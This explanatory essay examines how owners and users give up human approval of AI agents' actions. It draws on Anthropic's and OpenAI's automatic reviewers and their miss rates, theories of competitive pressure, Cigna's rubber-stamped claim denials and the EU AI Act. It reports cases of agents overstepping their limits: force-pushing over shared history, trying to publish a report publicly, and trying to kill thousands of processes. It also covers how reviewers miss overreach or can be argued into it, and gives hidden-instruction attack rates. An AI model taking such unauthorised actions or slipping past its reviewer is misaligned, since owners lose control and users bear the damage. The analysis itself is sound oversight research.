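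High stakes alone do not seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. About a third of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven kinds of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent the whole profession.

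Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with automatic review. Unlike the experiment, this analysis covers people working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. Because the analysis includes only flagged sessions, it does not show how common such harm is overall.

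### What the automatic reviewer gets wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the reviewer works. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, skip review. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can usually reverse them with version control. Everything else goes to a first check that gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model considers it again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

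Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 11% that the reviewer missed in August is within that range, though that figure comes from a newer version and different commands.

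Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented proportion). The first check alone would wrongly block about 850 harmless actions and miss, on average, fewer than one dangerous one. Adding the second check would reduce the wrong blocks to about 40 but raise the misses to between one and two. Reviewers like the testers would miss eight or nine. Anthropic therefore accepts roughly one more dangerous action to avoid about 800 wrong refusals, which seems sensible for a website under development but less so for a hospital's patient records.

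In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a shared project), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but never agreed to the overwrite. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, a user who wants to lift such a block must now name the specific target. "You can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch, the line of work that the agent would overwrite.

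The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that it created the files it wants to delete. The office manager who approves the deletion of "old temporary data" does not have this protection. Removing the explanations also means the reviewer knows less about where the details in a command came from. If the agent wants to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

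A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that a workaround can feel like overreach if the objection was to the action's purpose rather than its method. Anthropic had a similar case after an ordinary failure, when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic reviewer stopped it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer fails to give a verdict, the action does not run, just as it would not run under human approval if the user did not answer.

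### The default changes

In March 2026 automatic review, which Anthropic calls auto mode, was an optional preview. Anthropic recommended it mainly to people who would otherwise have run Claude Code with no checks. Anthropic wrote in the engineering post that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Large companies and customers who paid by usage could still choose whether to turn it on.

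A later version, 2.1.283, made auto mode the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the change. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on individual and team plans, which brings automatic review to many people who do not write code. Users can still return to prompts with a keystroke, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Organisations that have set up Claude Code to comply with US health-privacy law still start with prompts.

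According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. In February the company had called such questions an important kind of oversight. The automatic reviewer can stop a dangerous command, but it can't replace asking the user what they want. If Claude misunderstands the task and writes 2,000 lines of harmless but useless code, the reviewer has no grounds to block it.

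Codex also offers automatic review, but relies more on its sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands there without asking, but it has no network access. In April 2026 OpenAI added an option for a second agent, instead of the user, to review requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. In tests on artificial cases of overreach, the reviewer caught 90.3%, close to Anthropic's results on different tests. OpenAI's staff mostly use automatic review in the Codex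 desktop app, but the company's May 2026 documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer. The reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, so Codex can delete a file in the chosen folder without any review, even if it is the only copy.

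## Why owners and users give up the veto

Many Claude Code users had stopped answering permission prompts before Anthropic made automatic review the default in August 2026. Writers on AI risk had expected something like this for at least a decade. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks. One was an "Oracle AI", which only answers questions and leaves all action to people. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered this safer than an AI that acts freely, but they doubted that its owners would keep it limited to answering questions.

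### Rivals who do not wait

An owner who lets an oracle act on its own gets more out of it. The survey's first example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm whose traders approve every order will lose to one that lets its programs trade without approval. Longer-term investors also gain from acting faster than their competitors and from programs that combine more kinds of information. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expect financial firms to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, with little opportunity for anyone to check the decisions.

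Their second example is military. The US was already planning to move from operators who order each attack to operators who supervise robots and step in when something goes wrong, and the Pentagon's current push for speed is consistent with that plan. They expect autonomous systems to dominate any broad field that combines high stakes, opponents and a need to act fast, and suggest corporate management, fraud detection and warfare as examples. Once an owner's opponents use autonomous AI, the owner "might have little choice" but to hand over more control.

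Some owners may give up the veto for personal or moral reasons unrelated to rivals. A person close to death might release a dangerous AI because even a small chance that it saves them is better than almost certain death. That is rational for someone who cares mainly about their own survival, but it endangers everyone else. Some designers might free an advanced AI because they think it deserves freedom.

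The argument from competition works best for decisions that are small, fast and frequent. It is weaker for corporate management, because a board can take a month to decide whether to build a factory, so an hour's wait for approval matters little, and the directors have to answer to shareholders if the factory fails. Even where competition rules out human approval, owners can keep a pre-set limit, since checking an order against it takes almost no time.

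### The slowest step

Gwern Branwen (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with two claims, one about economics and one about learning. Unlike an agent, a "tool" AI only gives people information, as a map program does when it suggests a route.

The economic claim uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps take up a larger share of the total time. If a person's check takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical case in which a person takes two minutes to approve each piece of an agent's work.

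| Agent's working time | Total with approval | Speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 3 times |
| 6 seconds | 2 minutes 6 seconds | 21 times |

The person works at the same speed in every row, but the owner loses more by waiting as the agent gets faster. An owner might therefore drop approval even though the agent is no safer.

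Gwern adds that people may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

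Chess players can find this out because every game has a result, but an office manager who approves deletions has no similar measure. Gwern also points out that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts whether pilots make flights safer overall. This evidence is weaker because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think can learn more from the same effort. For example, a medical trial that stops as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it has every option the tool has. The proof assumes that the agent has enough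 data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The learning claim, even if right, gives an owner little reason to give up approval. Most of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of an image to examine more closely, take place inside the computer. An owner can leave those to the system and still require a person's approval before it deletes a file or sends money. Approval would slow learning only when the system has to learn from the effects of its actions on the world. The economic claim is the one that matters here because it applies to every approval that takes time.

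Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### How many users turned the prompts off

Coding agents offer a partial test of the prediction. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at least once bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines two very different choices, and it counts even a cautious programmer who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless test. It is more telling that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed, because the agent then worked unsupervised unless the user happened to be watching.

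Users also wrote standing permissions. In June, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same. Users also load instructions written by other people. Sanko and Tian (2026) estimate in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* that about one in seventeen shared sets of agent instructions contains a line that loosens human oversight, usually just to keep work moving.

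These figures fit the prediction that people will give up approval, but not quite the reason given for it. Programmers are not competing with rivals over milliseconds, but they do find prompts tedious and can turn them off with a few keystrokes. The payroll company Gusto adopted automatic review because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Speed may matter more to employers. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight so that finished code changes are ready for people to review in the morning. If those agents had to ask about each command, they would stop at the first one until someone was available to approve it.

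Anthropic also reports that, among the team and enterprise customers that adopted automatic review, its users ship about 25% more pull requests. Some or all of that difference may come from who chose to use it, since busy programmers had the most to gain and were probably the first to turn it on. Suppose a company's busiest programmers already shipped ten pull requests a week and their colleagues eight. If only the busiest switch, they will ship 25% more than the rest even if automatic review has no effect.

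Anthropic does not say whether it compared these users with their colleagues or with their own earlier output. If it used their earlier output, better models could account for some of the gain. The number of pull requests also does not measure the size or quality of the changes.

An employer could settle the question by assigning automatic review to some teams at random. The change of default on 14 August created a rougher experiment, because individual and team plans switched while large companies still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in these two groups would give better evidence than comparing volunteers with everyone else. Even if the 25% gain is real, it would come from replacing a person's approval with a program's, not from removing review.

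### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

An owner can also keep the approval step but drop the checking that made it useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that people who formally make the decision may lack the time, motivation, knowledge or confidence to check an AI's advice. They describe a concern that as doctors come to trust APACHE, a program that advises them, they may follow its recommendations automatically and find them harder to challenge. Officials already protect themselves from blame by following procedures to the letter, and following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better.

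In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to former employees, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed claim denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former employee said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a program called PXDX, far less capable than a modern AI model, to check each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If the two did not match, the program marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed it.

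Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid reviewing each denial by hand. Processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had paid many of the cheaper claims instead. Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, said reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

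Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Short review times do not prove that the denials were wrong. If the list was sound, a doctor who opened every file might have reached the same answer in most cases. But a doctor cannot find the exceptions in 1.2 seconds, and finding them is the main reason to involve a doctor.

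One exception was Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 blood test Cigna had refused to cover. The test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

An appeal like his works as a veto, since the denial stands unless the patient objects. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Although the company formally had an approval scheme, it worked more like a veto scheme in which almost no patients used their veto.

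In the simple model of when to ask for approval, the owner bears the harm from mistakes, but at Cigna the patients bore it. Suppose a proper review costs an insurer $25, and one denial in ten wrongly leaves a patient with a $350 bill. Review would save patients an average of $35 per denied claim. The insurer would spend $25 on the review and an average of $35 on claims it could no longer reject, a total loss of $60. An insurer that considers only its own finances would therefore not choose to review more carefully.

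Time targets can have a similar effect when a person does open the file. A later ProPublica article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Some of the doctors objected that they could not review the cases well in that time.

### The case that people are right to relax

People may relax supervision because the system has proved reliable, just as a manager might stop reading all of a new employee's emails after a month of finding few problems. Experienced Claude Code users turn off approval prompts more often than beginners, but they also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that many of them are still paying attention.

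AI systems can also do good work with no human help. Ghanem (2026) wants people to keep certain roles in software security, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites the final of a 2025 contest that prohibited human involvement. The contest was run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. Each task cost about $152 on average. Asking a person to approve every step would have slowed this work and might not have improved it.

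Newer models are also harder to trick. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, testers hid malicious instructions in material an agent would read, such as a web page. With permission prompts bypassed and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. With automatic review, none succeeded.

Needless supervision does harm too. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance while many of them were waiting for human answers, and a fighter jet that waited for an unconscious pilot's approval would crash. Approval prompts take programmers' time and, as Anthropic's experiment with testers showed, may give little protection.

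This is a strong case for giving up reviews that don't work, but a weaker one for giving up review altogether. In the same test of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access. Bypassing prompts can therefore be about 200 times as risky with one model as with another, at least against these attacks, so users can't infer much about one agent's safety from their experience with another.

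A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose an agent has deleted 1,000 folders without a harmful mistake. Its true rate of harmful deletions could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a harmful deletion costs $10,000, the expected loss could reach $30 per folder, which would pay for a fairly careful check. The record also includes only the mistakes somebody noticed.

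Anthropic's staff have seen how large a rare mistake can be. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors during training jobs. The automatic reviewer stopped it.

### Telling earned trust from temptation

The timing of people's decisions to turn off prompts would help show why they did it, which the number of people can't. If they trust the agent because it has been reliable, they should relax oversight after a long run of good results and tighten it after a serious mistake, a change of model or a move to unfamiliar work. If they are giving in to temptation, they will relax it when a deadline approaches, when the company cuts staff or when a competitor does the same, regardless of the agent's record.

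It would also help to know which actions people stop checking. If the system has earned their trust, they should stop first where mistakes are easy to reverse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of potentially harmful systems reported approving less carefully than others. That is some reason for concern, though perhaps they had better tests. Records of what people approved, sorted by how much damage each action could do, would be more convincing than self-reports.

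Owners can collect such evidence before they relax supervision. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, how urgent the action is, whether the result is verifiable, and whether an attacker might interfere. An urgent, reversible action with an easily checked result is a good candidate for autonomy.

Ghanem also proposes a test of whether a reviewer adds independent protection. The owner measures how often the reviewer misses flaws made by the system it reviews, and divides that by how often it misses flaws planted from another source. If it misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the reviewer and the system share blind spots. This is a particular danger when one AI model reviews the work of another from the same family. The test also works for human reviewers,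 who may repeat the machine's errors if they read its verdict before forming their own view.

### What liability can and cannot do

The temptation to give up the veto is weaker for owners who have to pay for mistakes. Knight lost its own money, so it had good reason to want limits that worked, but it still failed to connect them. When other people bear the loss, a lawsuit can shift some of it to the owner. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members sued the company in California, alleging that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim.

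Lawsuits depend on someone noticing the harm, tracing it to the system and deciding that suing is worth the trouble. Few people would sue on their own over a $350 bill. A court may also not rule until years after the company has recorded the savings.

Liability can encourage approval in name only, because a company that expects to be sued may want to be able to show that a person signed. A court could detect this by asking how long the reviewer had, what information they saw and how often they said no. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports experts' view that an overseer needs enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to recognise when something is wrong, but a doctor who has all three may still be unable to use them in 1.2 seconds.

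### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

EU law requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring and policing. *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting where it is used.

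The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". The state matters because stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was when Waymo's cars stopped in live traffic.

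Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a veto scheme could satisfy it. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

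The article also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it does not set a minimum catch rate or a minimum time for each decision. Awareness may not help much without the kind of practice that the Patriot crews lacked.

None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied Article 14 to most of the high-risk uses it lists from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under the new version of *Article 113*, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Lawmakers said that late technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the amendments would not lower the level of protection.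 But companies now have sixteen more months to build habits and products around lighter supervision before the first of these duties applies. Even then, ordinary coding agents will usually fall outside the high-risk category.

### Autonomy that a system has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts part of the temptation argument. In the companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that as agents take longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which found that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users natural incentives to provide less of it.

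One proposal is to have people decide at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help. Singapore's framework for agents asks organisations to require approval at important checkpoints, and lists four triggers: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, also asks before taking actions with real-world consequences. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

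Bengio and colleagues would let owners relax approval as an agent demonstrates its reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base this on data about the agent's performance. Defenders of lighter supervision say users already do something close to this, but most users have no such data. For example, a user might click "don't ask again" after seeing only ten harmless commands.

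The companion report has no legal force and does not specify how long or how good a record an agent needs before it can act with less supervision. The methods it lists can also become formalities. One is batch review, and Cigna's doctors were already reviewing claims in batches of 50.
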